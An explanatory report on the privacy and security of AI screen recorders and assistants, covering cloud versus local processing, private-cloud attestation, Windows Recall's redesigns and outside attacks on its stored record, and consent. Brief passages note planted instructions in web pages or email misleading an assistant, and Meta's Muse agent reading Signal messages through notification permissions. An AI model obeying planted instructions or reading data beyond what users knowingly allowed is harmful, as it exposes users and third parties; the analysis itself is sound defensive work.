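Every filter and summary needs software that reads the frame first, so whoever runs that software may see the screen before the filter removes anything. Developers divide the work in four main ways:

- **Everything local.** Capture, OCR, summaries and answers all run on the user's machine.
- **Local capture, cloud analysis.** The device records the screen and a company's servers interpret it, as with Chronicle.
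- **Local redaction before upload.** Software on the device masks private content and sends the rest, as CAPED does for phone agents.
- **Private cloud.** The device sends data to servers that their operator has designed to be unable to read.

The table shows what each arrangement does about the adversaries described earlier.

| Arrangement | Vendor | Malware, or a person at the keyboard | Court or government | Hostile web page |
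|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything local | Receives nothing | Can read the record | Can seize the device | Can mislead the assistant, but can't get data out if the assistant has no network access |
| Cloud analysis | Receives frames, text or events | Can read the record | Can also demand what the vendor kept | Can mislead the assistant |
| Redaction before upload | Receives what the filter misses or lets through | Can read the record, unmasked if the device keeps the originals | Can also demand the masked copies | Can mislead the assistant |
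| Private cloud | Should be unable to read the data | Can read the record | Finds nothing stored on the server, but may order changes to the software | Can mislead the assistant |

The malware column is almost the same in every row because the record ends up in the same place wherever it is processed. A private cloud keeps nothing after it answers, so the device has to store the history.

### What a laptop can do by itself

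Capturing and searching text takes little computing power. At the speed Zhao measured, OCR with Presidio would process a day's frames in less than an hour. Iyamu's software condensed a full day of capture in 68 milliseconds without an AI model. Storage grows steadily, though, and at the rate of Iyamu's database, 250 working days would take up about 47 GB.

Understanding pictures takes far more computing resources. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB of memory when compressed to four bits per parameter, and about 16 GB at 16 bits, which is the total memory of many laptops. Apple offers its most powerful on-device model only on Macs and iPads with at least 12 GB of memory, the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models and the newest Vision Pro headset.

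Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCAL*, tried to reduce this cost by deciding which screenshots deserve a look. Their system runs entirely on a MacBook with an M4 chip and 16 GB of memory, using the 8-billion-parameter model qwen3:8b. It processes a session in five steps:

1. The software takes a screenshot at each user action, notes the application and window title, and drops invalid captures.
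2. A text model reads only the applications and titles, groups the actions into tasks and picks the screenshots worth examining.
3. A vision-language model describes those screenshots.
4. The software files each description in a separate memory for its task.
5. A model writes a summary of each task from that task's memory alone.

The researchers tested it on 420 sessions that they assembled from 2,572 screenshots of video editing, image editing, slide-making and similar work. The sessions averaged about 17 actions. The main measure is based on how many key facts the summaries kept, with a double penalty for facts filed under the wrong task. A summary that got seven of ten facts right, misfiled one and left out two would score 7 ÷ (7 + 2 + 2), or 0.64. GPT-5 also graded the summaries from 1 to 5. The results below are for the 320 sessions that mixed several tasks.

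| Method | Tokens per session | Key facts | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every screenshot, no memory | 45,240 | 0.38 | 2.96 |
| Every screenshot, one shared memory | 47,625 | 0.66 | 3.47 |
| Selected screenshots, one shared memory | 21,260 | 0.42 | 3.41 |
| FOCAL: selected screenshots, a memory per task | 17,913 | 0.61 | 4.16 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the first row, where FOCAL used 60 per cent fewer tokens and kept many more facts. FOCAL's advantage over the second row is less clear, because that method kept slightly more facts, though it needed 2.7 times as many tokens and got a lower grade. The researchers didn't test separate memories with every screenshot, so the table doesn't show how much the selection step loses.

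They also didn't measure speed or battery use. To estimate the time roughly, suppose each of Iyamu's 2,525 daily frames used as many tokens as an action in these sessions, and the laptop processed 200 tokens a second. FOCAL would then need about three and a half hours of computing per day, and reading every screenshot would take about nine, longer than the working day itself. Both figures are probably too high, because real recorders produce many near-identical frames that software could skip, but the gap between them is why selection matters on a laptop.

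Separate memories could also help privacy. If Ana opens her chat with Tom, FOCAL would probably store it apart from the electricity bill, and an assistant could answer a question about the bill without reading the chat. The assistant would still see the notification banner, because FOCAL sorts by application and title, and the banner appears in a frame with the payment page's title.

### Sending the frames away

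*MIRIX* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes an assistant that takes a screenshot every 1.5 seconds and discards any that look like earlier ones. It updates its memory after collecting 20 distinct images, which usually takes about a minute. At that pace, it would send about 9,600 screenshots to Google in eight hours for processing by its Gemini models. Wang and Chen promise "secure local storage to ensure privacy", but this protects the finished memories, not the screenshots sent to Google.

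An earlier version sent the images to GPT-4 and took about 50 seconds per update. Uploading each screenshot as soon as it arrives and switching to Gemini cut the delay to under five seconds. But immediate upload leaves no time to remove sensitive data first. Ana can't delete the last few minutes of screenshots before they leave her laptop, and a filter can't hold a frame back to check whether the next one shows a password it missed.

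MIRIX also keeps some data that other developers try to filter out. The Knowledge Vault in its memory stores exact copies of passwords, addresses and access keys for the assistant to use later. Access controls protect the most sensitive entries, but a cloud model has to read a password on the screen before the software can store it there. For small devices such as smart glasses, Wang and Chen suggest keeping the vault on the device and moving bulkier material, such as documents, to the cloud. That would protect Ana's passwords but could send a letter from her doctor to the cloud.

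The test used a month of screenshots from each of three doctoral students, up to 20,000 per person. The system answered questions 35 per cent more accurately than a standard retrieval system and stored 99.9 per cent less data. The test compared ways of organising memory and included no local model, so it doesn't show that the task needs cloud processing.

Redacting on the device first would reduce what the company receives, though the task-based masking that Shen and colleagues tested still let a good deal through. A filter's mistake also matters more after an upload. Ana can delete a password the filter missed from her own disk, but she depends on the company's retention rules to remove it from a server.

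### When only the storage is local

Screenpipe keeps its recordings on the user's machine, but data from them can still leave it, depending on which assistant the user connects. If Ana connects Screenpipe to an assistant whose model runs on a company's servers and asks about her bill, the company receives the matching passages along with her question, even though it never had access to the database.

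This exposes much less than Chronicle's design, which sent screen content to a server whether or not the user asked anything. How much it exposes depends on how the assistant searches. The raw rows for one of Iyamu's days were 126,812 tokens, compared with roughly 1,500 for the condensed record. An assistant that fetches whole days of raw rows as a precaution would upload most of what the recorder captured.

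Iyamu's own test also sent data off the device. The recorder and the compiler ran locally, but Claude models, which run on servers, answered the questions. Iyamu's software offers assistants six functions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. One function lists the email and messaging windows a user had open, with their titles. Even without typed text, this list can reveal to a remote model whom Ana wrote to and about what.

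To keep everything local, Ana would also have to run the answering model on her own machine. A less demanding safeguard is to show her the selected passages before they leave her machine, as long as this happens rarely enough that she keeps reading them.

### How Siri and Gemini divide the work

Siri AI keeps its search index of the user's content on the device, along with the App Toolbox, which supports actions in apps. Its models run both on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's private cloud. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, a request may go to Private Cloud Compute to determine whether the device, the web or information from the user's apps can best answer it. A request that the device ends up handling can therefore still pass through a server. People who don't turn on Siri AI don't use Private Cloud Compute for Siri requests.

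Apple doesn't specify there how much of the screen is sent with a question about it. YugaTech, a technology news site, reports that when a Mac user selects part of the screen and asks Siri about it, the detailed image analysis runs on Private Cloud Compute. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent months forensically investigating Android and iOS because the companies have published too little about how their agents read app data.

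Apple's promise that Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing doesn't cover search requests. Apple stores these, including those made through Siri, and uses them to improve its products unless the user turns off a setting called Help Apple Improve Search.

Traffic tests have found similar gaps before. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) reported that messages dictated through the older Siri, including WhatsApp messages, went to Apple servers outside Private Cloud Compute, even when the task didn't require it. That test predates Siri AI. Apple now lets users check part of the traffic themselves by exporting a log of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute.

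Since October, iPhone users have also been able to exclude chosen apps from Siri AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked for this because many AI features need cloud processing, which could send the content of a secure messaging app off a phone without its owner knowing (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*).

Gemini divides the work more simply. When a user taps one of the suggestions that appear over an app, Google uploads what is on the screen or in the open file. Tapping most suggestions submits the content immediately, although users can turn that off. Google's instructions for the feature refer privacy questions to the general privacy page for Gemini apps and don't mention Private AI Compute, the company's private cloud. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, that system was first used for Magic Cue, which offers suggestions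 on Pixel 10 phones, and for transcript summaries in the Recorder app. Google does list screen content among the data the system is meant to process.

### Checking a server nobody can look inside

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) requires servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards. Apple's own staff must be unable to see the data, even during processing. Administrators must have no special access to a running server, and an attacker must be unable to single out one person's requests.

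Users can't see any of this for themselves, so both companies rely on remote attestation, a way for a server to prove what software it is running:

1. When the server starts, a security chip calculates a digest of its software. A digest is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The chip signs the digest with a key built into the hardware.
3. Another machine compares the digest with a list of approved software.
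4. If they match, the user's device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it.

Apple lets outsiders check more of its server system than Google does. Apple publishes the server software, provides research tools and gives security researchers access to live servers in a research mode. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google committed to publishing digests, which let a researcher confirm that two copies of a program are identical but don't show what the program does. Google relied on an audit by the security firm NCC Group to check what its software does.

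The third step also differed because an internal Google service checked each server and gave approved ones a secret key. The user's device trusted any server with that key, so outsiders had to trust Google's checking service. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence directly, to reduce the risk of someone modifying the system undetected.

Apple's system became harder to assess in June 2026, when it expanded beyond Apple's own hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most demanding tasks, such as those where a model uses tools, now run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple still approves all the software. It also keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of the machines, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent hardware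 vendors, so that compromising one vendor is not enough to defeat the check.

Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. At the time, a Scientific American reporter judged in *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that the security of the Google-hosted part rested "largely on the company's word" until outsiders could inspect it. An earlier report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, released by Apple (2025), doesn't fill that gap because it examined Apple's controls over how it provisions the servers only up to July 2025.

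### What private servers leave open

In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green accepts that private clouds probably stop the provider from reading the data. But he argues that the provider is only a small part of the problem, because a useful assistant has to communicate with the outside world.

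His example is a business dinner for six. The assistant reads the user's messages, learns who is free and that a guest called Mike has an allergy, and asks a search service for a restaurant. To get a good answer, it might send the service thirty facts about the guests. The messages also mention that Mike is having an affair, and the server's hardware would not keep that fact out of the query. Tom's bad news from the hospital could be sent the same way if Ana asked for a quiet place to take him.

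A reader replied to Green that Siri's models have no access to the public internet and draw on an index that Apple maintains. If so, the queries wouldn't reach an outside search company. But Apple's October text describes Siri getting current information from the web. Either way, Apple itself receives search requests and stores them by default.

Green's other two objections don't depend on search. An email or web page with planted instructions can mislead a model on a private server as easily as anywhere else. The company that writes the assistant's instructions could also change them, or a government could force it to. Green cites British powers to demand changes to a provider's systems. Attestation would show that the server was running approved software, but the company decides which software to approve. Whittaker makes the same complaint about confidential computing, the hardware isolation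 behind these servers. In her view, it still lets providers decide how much privacy people get.

### The case for the cloud

Google first argues for servers on model quality: an assistant that anticipates a user's needs has to reason over a lot of personal context, and the models that do this best are too large for a phone. Better models can also protect privacy. In Brynjólfsson and colleagues' redaction test, large commercial models with editing tools outscored the best models small enough for a personal computer. Cheap or old laptops may not be able to run even the small models. Running the assistant on servers also lets a company fix a security flaw for every user at once, instead of waiting for millions of people to install an update.

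The quality argument is strongest for live help, when someone is waiting for an answer about what is on the screen. A recorder has more time, since Ana may not ask about Tuesday's bill until the following week. She gains little from cutting the delay from 50 seconds to five, and a slower local model could write the summaries while her laptop charges overnight. Preparing the record better can also make up for a smaller model. In Iyamu's test, the condensed record let the smaller of two Claude models match the larger one, although neither is small enough to run on a laptop.

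Making changes centrally also means that a bad change reaches everyone at once. Operating systems already install security updates automatically, so the cloud's speed advantage is smaller than it looks. A better filter on an ordinary server removes more sensitive data from what the company stores, but only after the company has received the unfiltered frame. Among server designs, only a private cloud avoids this, and only if its protections work as described.

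Overnight processing also has a drawback, because malware could copy the frames while they wait on the disk. Frames captured at nine in the morning would have to stay there until the laptop was free to process them, well past the six hours after which Chronicle deleted its screenshots.

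## Securing the stored record: the case of Windows Recall

Processing everything on the laptop leaves the whole record on its disk, where one file may hold months of someone's activity. Encryption can protect the record, but a program has to decrypt it before its owner can use it. Windows Recall shows how much the record's security depends on that step. Microsoft has designed Recall's storage twice, and outside researchers have attacked both versions.

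### The first design

Microsoft announced Windows Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a chip that runs AI models efficiently, called a neural processing unit. Recall would extract the text from its screen snapshots on the device and store it in a searchable database. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), published on 7 June, Microsoft said that snapshots were encrypted and never left the machine, and that even an administrator could not view another user's snapshots.

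Researchers examined Recall before it went on sale. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, Kevin Beaumont described running it on a computer without an NPU. He found the extracted text in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. Microsoft had told reporters that a hacker could not take the data remotely, but Beaumont, quoted by 512 Pixels, replied that he had already automated the theft. He also ran a common infostealer on a machine with Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), Defender detected the malware, but its automatic clean-up came too late to save the data.

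Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist in Zürich, then released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted and displayed everything in Recall's database. "The database is unencrypted. It's all plain text," he said in *This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall*.

Microsoft and Hagenah could both be right, because they were describing different layers. Encryption at rest makes stored data unreadable without the key, and Windows can apply it to the whole disk. Disk encryption protects Ana's snapshots from a thief who takes the laptop while it is switched off, but not from programs that run after she signs in.

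In the 7 June post, Microsoft switched Windows Recall off by default, required users to prove they were present before searching, and promised to decrypt snapshots only after they did so. It also encrypted the search index. Microsoft still planned to release the feature on 18 June, but on 13 June it limited the release to the Windows Insider Program, whose members test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft vice president David Weston later told SecurityWeek that his engineers had rewritten the security model to make the snapshot store harder for malware to attack. Insiders got the new version in late 2024, and the public got it in April 2025.

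### How a search works in the new design

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) sets out the design that the company eventually released. Suppose Ana searches for her electricity bill:

1. She opens Windows Recall, and Windows Hello checks her face, fingerprint or PIN.
2. A background service passes her search to an enclave, an isolated area of memory.
3. Code in the enclave obtains the keys, searches the encrypted index and decrypts the matching snapshots.
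4. The enclave returns those snapshots to the background service.
5. The Recall window displays them.
6. After a time limit, the permission expires and she has to sign in again.

Windows encrypts each Recall snapshot with its own key and ties the keys to both the user's sign-in and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores secrets for one particular machine. Someone who copies the database to another computer, or signs in to a different account on the same laptop, therefore gets only encrypted data. The laptop also can't release the keys if it did not start up securely, which protects against an attacker who tampers with the software that loads before Windows.

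The enclave relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and separates the enclave from the rest of Windows. Cloud companies use the same technology to keep customers apart on shared computers. Neither an administrator nor the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read the enclave's memory. Malware with administrator rights normally controls a computer almost completely, so this is a real improvement on the first version, in which malware needed only Ana's own rights to read the record.

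Windows also runs the background service as a protected process, the type it uses for antivirus software, which limits other programs' access to its memory. The window in step 5 is not a protected process, and Microsoft classifies it as untrusted in its description of the architecture.

| Part of the design | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Off unless the user opts in | Recording people who never chose it | Everything, once the user turns it on |
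| Windows Hello | Someone who sits down at an unlocked laptop | Someone who knows the PIN |
| Keys tied to the chip and the user | Copied files, stolen disks, other accounts | Programs running when the user unlocks the record |
| Enclave | Theft of the keys, even by an administrator | Whatever the enclave hands out |
| Sensitive information filter | Saved passwords, card numbers and identity numbers | Anything the filter misses or doesn't look for |

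Windows Hello protects the record less well against people close to the user than against strangers. Users must first set up face or fingerprint recognition, but Microsoft then also accepts a PIN in case a sensor breaks. Avram Piltch, who tested the Insider version for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* in December 2024, could open the record with a four-digit PIN. He could also open it from another computer through the remote-access program TeamViewer. Microsoft limits repeated guesses, which slows someone trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs but doesn't stop a partner who has watched the user type the right one.

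### What the filter missed

A filter that keeps a password out of the record protects it better than encrypting the record does. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, the filter runs on the device and uses the same classification engine as Purview, a product that companies use to find and label sensitive documents. If it detects something sensitive, it discards the whole snapshot, as Tempo's first filter does, so nothing else on the screen is saved while the sensitive information is visible.

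Piltch tried the filter on five kinds of screen.

| Screen | Did Windows Recall save the private data? |
|---|---|
| Notepad, with a card number, user name and password | Yes |
| A loan application in PDF form, with a Social Security number and date of birth | Yes |
| A web form he wrote himself, asking for card details | Yes |
| The payment page of the online shop Pimoroni | No |
| The payment page of the online shop Adafruit | No |

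The Notepad result is the most surprising, because the words "Capital One Visa" were right beside the number. Piltch repeated the test with a real card of his own and got the same result. The real card matters because most of the other data was invented, and a careful filter could be right to ignore the roughly nine in ten random 16-digit numbers that fail the check-digit test for cards. At the two shops, Windows Recall saved only the screens before and after the form, or the form while it was blank.

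Five screens are too few to calculate a detection rate, and Piltch designed three of them to test the filter's limits. Still, people do fill in loan applications and keep passwords in text files. Microsoft said it would keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

Piltch tested the filter again for The Register in August 2025, four months after the public release. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* reports that the filter usually worked when the screen included a keyword such as "password". The failures in TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* include stored passwords, an unlabeled Social Security number, and a partly covered passport. Filters that match patterns and labels, such as Negi and Beshane's, are known to have these weaknesses. A filter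 that needs a label will do worst on notes people write for themselves, because they may not label a number they already know.

The same person ran both tests by hand on screens he chose, so they show that the filter has gaps but not how often those gaps matter in a normal week. Microsoft promised only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data. The filter isn't designed to recognise a message like Tom's, so it would keep his news out of the record only if Ana's card number happened to trigger it at the same moment.

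Users can also exclude applications and websites, but website exclusions have gaps. According to Microsoft, Windows Recall leaves out a listed site only when it is in the browser's current tab. Snapshots can still show the site's name among the open tabs or in the browser's history, and its content inside another page. If Ana excludes her clinic's website and then opens her browsing history, a snapshot can show when she visited it. Site exclusions work in Edge, Chrome, Firefox and Opera. In other browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Windows Recall filters out only private windows.

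### Hagenah's second finding

In April 2026 Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a demonstration against the redesigned version. He did not break the encryption, which he considers sound, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* quotes him calling the enclave "rock solid." The weakness he reported is in step 5 of Ana's search, when Windows passes the decrypted snapshots to the program that draws the Recall window. Other software running under her account can reach that program.

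An attacker with malware on the computer can steal data from Windows Recall without administrator rights, but only after the user signs in to Recall. Even if the user signs in just to look up one bill, Hagenah's tool can extract everything the recorder has ever captured, not only the snapshots on display, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026).

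The attacker may not have to wait for Ana to open the record. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) reports that malware can trigger the genuine Windows security prompt. Windows Hello then confirms that Ana is at the keyboard, but it cannot confirm that she wanted the record opened.

Beaumont tested the current version separately and wrote on 11 March that a program with a user's ordinary rights could read the database. He also wrote that the database held undisclosed fields tracking the user's activity, and that no security software raised an alert.

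Hagenah made two further claims that would be more damaging if true. iTnews reports that he found ways to extract screenshots and read some metadata, and to delete the record, without signing in through Windows Hello. Deletion could also destroy evidence that investigators need after an attack. GeekWire (2026) reports that he has withheld the details of some flaws until Microsoft fixes them, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious they are.

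### Did he cross a security boundary?

On 6 March 2026, Hagenah sent Microsoft his source code and instructions for reproducing the result. The company closed the case on 3 April, telling him that the behaviour did not bypass a security boundary or give unauthorised access to data.

A security boundary is a line that the makers of an operating system commit to defending, so any way to cross it counts as a flaw they should fix. Windows defends the line between one user and another, for example, but generally not the line between two ordinary programs run by the same person. Tech Brew explains that Windows deliberately lets programs interact, and that antivirus software depends on this. On this view, malware running under Ana's account has the same rights as Ana, and once she has unlocked the record it can see what she can see.

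Thurrott agrees with Microsoft, arguing that the software works as the company described, that it sends nothing to Microsoft's servers, and that anyone who is worried can leave it off. Malware running under someone's account can also do a lot of harm without Windows Recall, such as copying documents or watching what the person does next.

Microsoft's 2024 architecture post claimed that the time limit on each sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the user. Hagenah replied, in a LinkedIn post quoted by CSO Online, that his tool carries out exactly that scenario. "Microsoft says this is by design," he added. "That worries me."

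Microsoft can defend the word "restricts" to some extent, since a time limit can make an attack harder without stopping it. It is harder to defend the same post's claim that the only information to leave the enclave is what the user requests while using the feature. If Ana asks for an electricity bill and a program takes a year of snapshots, she did not request the other snapshots in any ordinary sense. Microsoft's answer holds under its definition of a boundary, but a customer who read the post in 2024 would have expected more protection.

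The redesign did make theft harder. In the first version, malware could copy the database at any moment, even if Ana never opened Windows Recall. Now it has to be present when she opens the feature, unless it can bring up the prompt itself. If she opens Recall once in an eight-hour day and the malware stays on her laptop for only ten minutes, the chance that she does so in that time is about 2 per cent. The chance approaches certainty if the malware stays for a week, and it rises immediately if the malware can bring up the prompt and she approves it out of habit. Hagenah considers the attack realistic for surveillance and for targeting particular people, but thinks the small number of suitable computers limits its use on a larger scale.

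### Protecting data while someone uses it

Encryption at rest protects a record while it is not in use. Software has to decrypt the record to search or display it, and the protection then depends on which programs can reach the decrypted copy. This is true of any encrypted store, including a password manager, but decrypting a screen history can expose an unusually large amount of information at once.

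Hagenah proposes two fixes. In the short term, Microsoft could protect the program that draws the window, which would block the technique he demonstrated. A lasting fix would always keep the decrypted snapshots inside the protected area. Either a protected process would draw the window, or Windows would combine the snapshots with the rest of the screen without giving their data to an ordinary program. He concedes that this would take more work.

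Even then, some data would have to leave the store. Ana will sometimes want to paste an invoice number into an e-mail, and Windows Recall lets users copy a snapshot to the clipboard, where other programs can read it. Software that captures the screen could also record whatever she is viewing. But the loss would be limited to the snapshots she had opened.

Microsoft could also limit how much each sign-in releases. Its design already restricts the rate of requests, but this evidently did not stop Hagenah's tool from extracting everything. At one snapshot every five seconds, a year of 250 eight-hour days produces up to 1.44 million snapshots. If each sign-in released no more than 200, a thief would need 7,200 sign-ins to get them all. The limit would inconvenience a user scrolling through a whole month, although small, blurred previews might be enough until the user picked a snapshot to open.

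Many assistants offer much less protection than this. OpenAI's Chronicle and Computer History kept their summaries as unencrypted files, and Iyamu's capture database relies on full-disk encryption. The table compares those designs with the two versions of Windows Recall.

| Situation | Windows Recall, 2024 | Windows Recall since 2025 | Unencrypted memory files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief takes a laptop that is switched off | Disk encryption protects the record | Disk encryption and separate keys protect it | Disk encryption protects the files, if it is on |
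| Malware runs, but the user hasn't opened the history | Copies everything | Gets encrypted data, unless Hagenah's unpublished findings hold up | Copies everything |
| Malware runs, and the user opens the history | Copies everything | Can copy everything through the display program | Copies everything |

Users can open unencrypted files in any text editor and correct or delete a wrong summary. These files also contain less than a store of images. A thief would get a written account of Ana's day from Computer History and pictures of her screen from Windows Recall. However, the unencrypted files are readable all day, so even malware that runs only briefly can take them.

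Assistants that act on the record also make the decryption problem harder. Windows Recall mainly displays the record to a person, and Microsoft could in principle build a protected path from the enclave to the screen. A language model has to receive the decrypted text itself. If the model runs as an ordinary program or on a server, the text leaves the enclave's control. An assistant that consults the history in the background would also need standing permission to open it, which would remove much of the benefit of asking the user to sign in.

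### Windows Recall at the end of 2026

Windows Recall remains an optional feature of Copilot+ PCs. GeekWire reported in spring 2026 that fewer than 10 per cent of Windows 11 computers could run it. This limited availability has reduced the harm from its flaws more than any design decision. Some institutions have refused it. In April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned of "substantial and unacceptable" challenges to security, legality and privacy, and strongly urged administrators to disable it.

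Microsoft's plans for Windows Recall are uncertain. Windows Central's *You won* reported in January 2026 that the company was rethinking the feature. In the passage quoted in Overclock3D's *We win?*, unnamed sources said Microsoft believed that Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name. However, *Windows 11* (2026), a notice of 9 November on the German site FinanzNachrichten, reported that Microsoft was apparently planning a wider rollout after some changes. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft intends to revise Recall and then promote it again, but the company has confirmed neither.

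The company has also tested Context Vault, which TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes as an app that takes no automatic screenshots and stores only what the user adds by hand. Tom's message would be stored only if Ana saved it, but she would also have to remember to save the bill.

Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, found no evidence that Project Pantheon will replace Windows Recall, and Microsoft has not announced a release. The tested version can use AI models in the cloud and includes a connection that could let other companies' tools, such as Claude and the code editor Cursor, read what the user has saved. Microsoft has reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them. Without separate permissions, a single malicious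 or careless tool with access to the saved data could read all of it.

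## Consent of users, the people on their screens, and employees

A user who turns on a screen recorder also decides whether other people's messages are recorded. When an employer installs one, that decision can cover thousands of staff and everyone who writes to them. Users, bystanders and employees differ in how much they can find out about the recording beforehand and how easily they can refuse it.

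### Four forms of consent for users

An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, while a default-on feature runs until the user turns it off. Layered consent divides the decision among several settings or people, and revocable consent lets the user withdraw it later. Most products combine these forms.

Windows Recall has been opt-in since its redesign, and so are most of its rivals, but these tools differ in what they can read once turned on. Siri AI can read every app on the phone except those the user has excluded. Gemini reads data from connected apps only after the user has linked them. But its screen reading has no list of apps, according to the Chinese-language guide *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), which summarises the Electronic Frontier Foundation's advice on both assistants.

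| Product | Who turns it on | What it can then read | Control over single apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Recall | The user | The screen, minus exclusions | User can exclude apps and sites |
| Computer History at work | An administrator, then the employee | Approved apps and sites | Lists to include or exclude |
| Siri AI | The user | Every app | Exclusion list since October 2026 |
| Gemini's screen reading | The user | Whichever app is open | None |
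| Meta's staff tracking at launch | The employer | Work apps and sites on Meta's list | None for the employee |

Layered permissions can mislead people about what they have allowed. Users link particular apps to Muse, an AI agent from Facebook's owner, Meta, through its Connector tool, so Muse appears to have access only to those apps. Reuters tested this with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android, Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages from notifications although nobody had connected Signal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). Laurente-Ticong's *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (2026) reports that Muse also reached Signal messages through system permissions on Macs. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

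Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Users probably did press "allow", but someone who lets an agent see notifications during setup may be thinking of delivery updates, and the phone doesn't ask about each sender. Even some Meta employees did not expect this access. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a Meta employee whose agent reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer a Signal message from her sister. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other internal posts described Muse posting bank balances. Meta called the cases isolated incidents.

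Google bundles permissions in a similar way. Its Device Assistance setting lets Gemini both start timers and read notifications, so someone who turns it on to use a timer also agrees to have their messages read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supposes that most people have turned it on.

### What a person can know in advance

When Ana turns on a screen recorder, she can find out which company makes it, where it stores her data and for how long, if the documentation is clear, but she can't know what will appear on her screen over the next six months. While deciding whether to record her bills, she has no reason to think about biopsy results that might appear later.

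A user also can't predict what the software will infer. In the Tempo study, the lead author could have predicted that the recorder would see food orders and election news, but probably not that the software would infer a goal about loneliness abroad from them.

A product may also change after a person consents to it. When OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, anyone who had weighed up the first design had to assess the new one. Apple's October update, iOS 27.2, added the exclusion list and also let Siri AI draw on voicemail, Safari browsing history, photographs attached to messages and the names of calendar invitees. *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* points out that this applies to people who already used Siri AI. The assistant they had turned on in September could read less than the one they had in November.

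A single agreement at the start therefore covers the software better than the content it records. Users can also forget about it, like the Tempo participant who forgot that the system was running. A developer could ask again after a week and show the user ten of the summaries written so far, including some that name other people. Ana would then judge examples from her own life instead of a description of a feature. One such review a month would be bearable, unlike the roughly 240 questions a day that a recorder would ask at MaskClaw's rate.

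Withdrawing consent undoes less than people may expect. Turning off the recorder leaves a user's old summaries and chats in place. If a company has already trained a model on someone's data, deleting the data doesn't remove what the model learned, so a right to withdraw protects people much less after training than before.

### Why Ana's consent does not cover Tom

Ana can accept the risks of screen recording for herself, but not for Tom, whose biopsy result appears on her screen. If the result leaks, he is the one who might lose a job offer or have to explain himself to his family. He chose to tell Ana, but he never agreed to share the result with the company whose model summarises her day, and he can't withdraw from an arrangement he doesn't know about.

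A recorder copies every message from every correspondent without anyone deciding that a particular one should be kept, and Ana may not notice. When Ana repeats a secret herself, she chooses to do it, about one message, and Tom can hold her to account. It can be argued that Tom accepted the risk of exposure when he pressed "send", since Ana could always have shown her phone to a friend or copied his words into a diary without his formal consent. This is a fair point about what the law should forbid private people to do, and it explains why few would blame Ana, but it is a weaker defence of the recorder.

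Tom also can't judge his exposure. If he writes to 50 people and one in ten of them runs a recorder, five people hold searchable copies of what he tells them, and his messaging app doesn't show him which five.

Software could try to ask Tom for consent. Video-meeting programs show everyone a notice when someone records, and a messaging app could do the same for a chat. But a notice that appears after Tom has sent a message is too late for that message, and it would tell all Ana's contacts which tools she uses. A simpler rule would be for the recorder to leave out other people's words by default, storing that Tom wrote at 16:40 but not what he wrote. Ana then couldn't use the recording to look up a promise a colleague made in a chat, which is the kind of thing people want to look up.

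### How Signal blocks screen capture

Signal has taken the decision partly out of the recipient's hands, starting with Windows. In May 2025, shortly after the public release of the redesigned Windows Recall, Signal began blocking screenshots of its chats by default on Windows 11. Microsoft gave developers no setting for keeping an app out of Recall, so Signal used the flag that streaming services use to stop people from capturing movies. The flag marks a window as protected content, and according to Microsoft's documentation, nothing in a marked window appears in Recall or any other screenshot program. A screenshot of a Signal chat shows an empty window.

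Signal's flag against screen capture blocks Windows Recall, but it also blocks people who have a good reason to take a screenshot. Signal acknowledged that some screen readers and magnifiers, which people with poor eyesight depend on, might stop working properly. It made the protection easy to switch off, with a warning and a confirmation to prevent accidents. Signal also asked why Microsoft excluded private browser windows from Recall by default but not private messages, which is a good question, since the operating system already had the mechanism.

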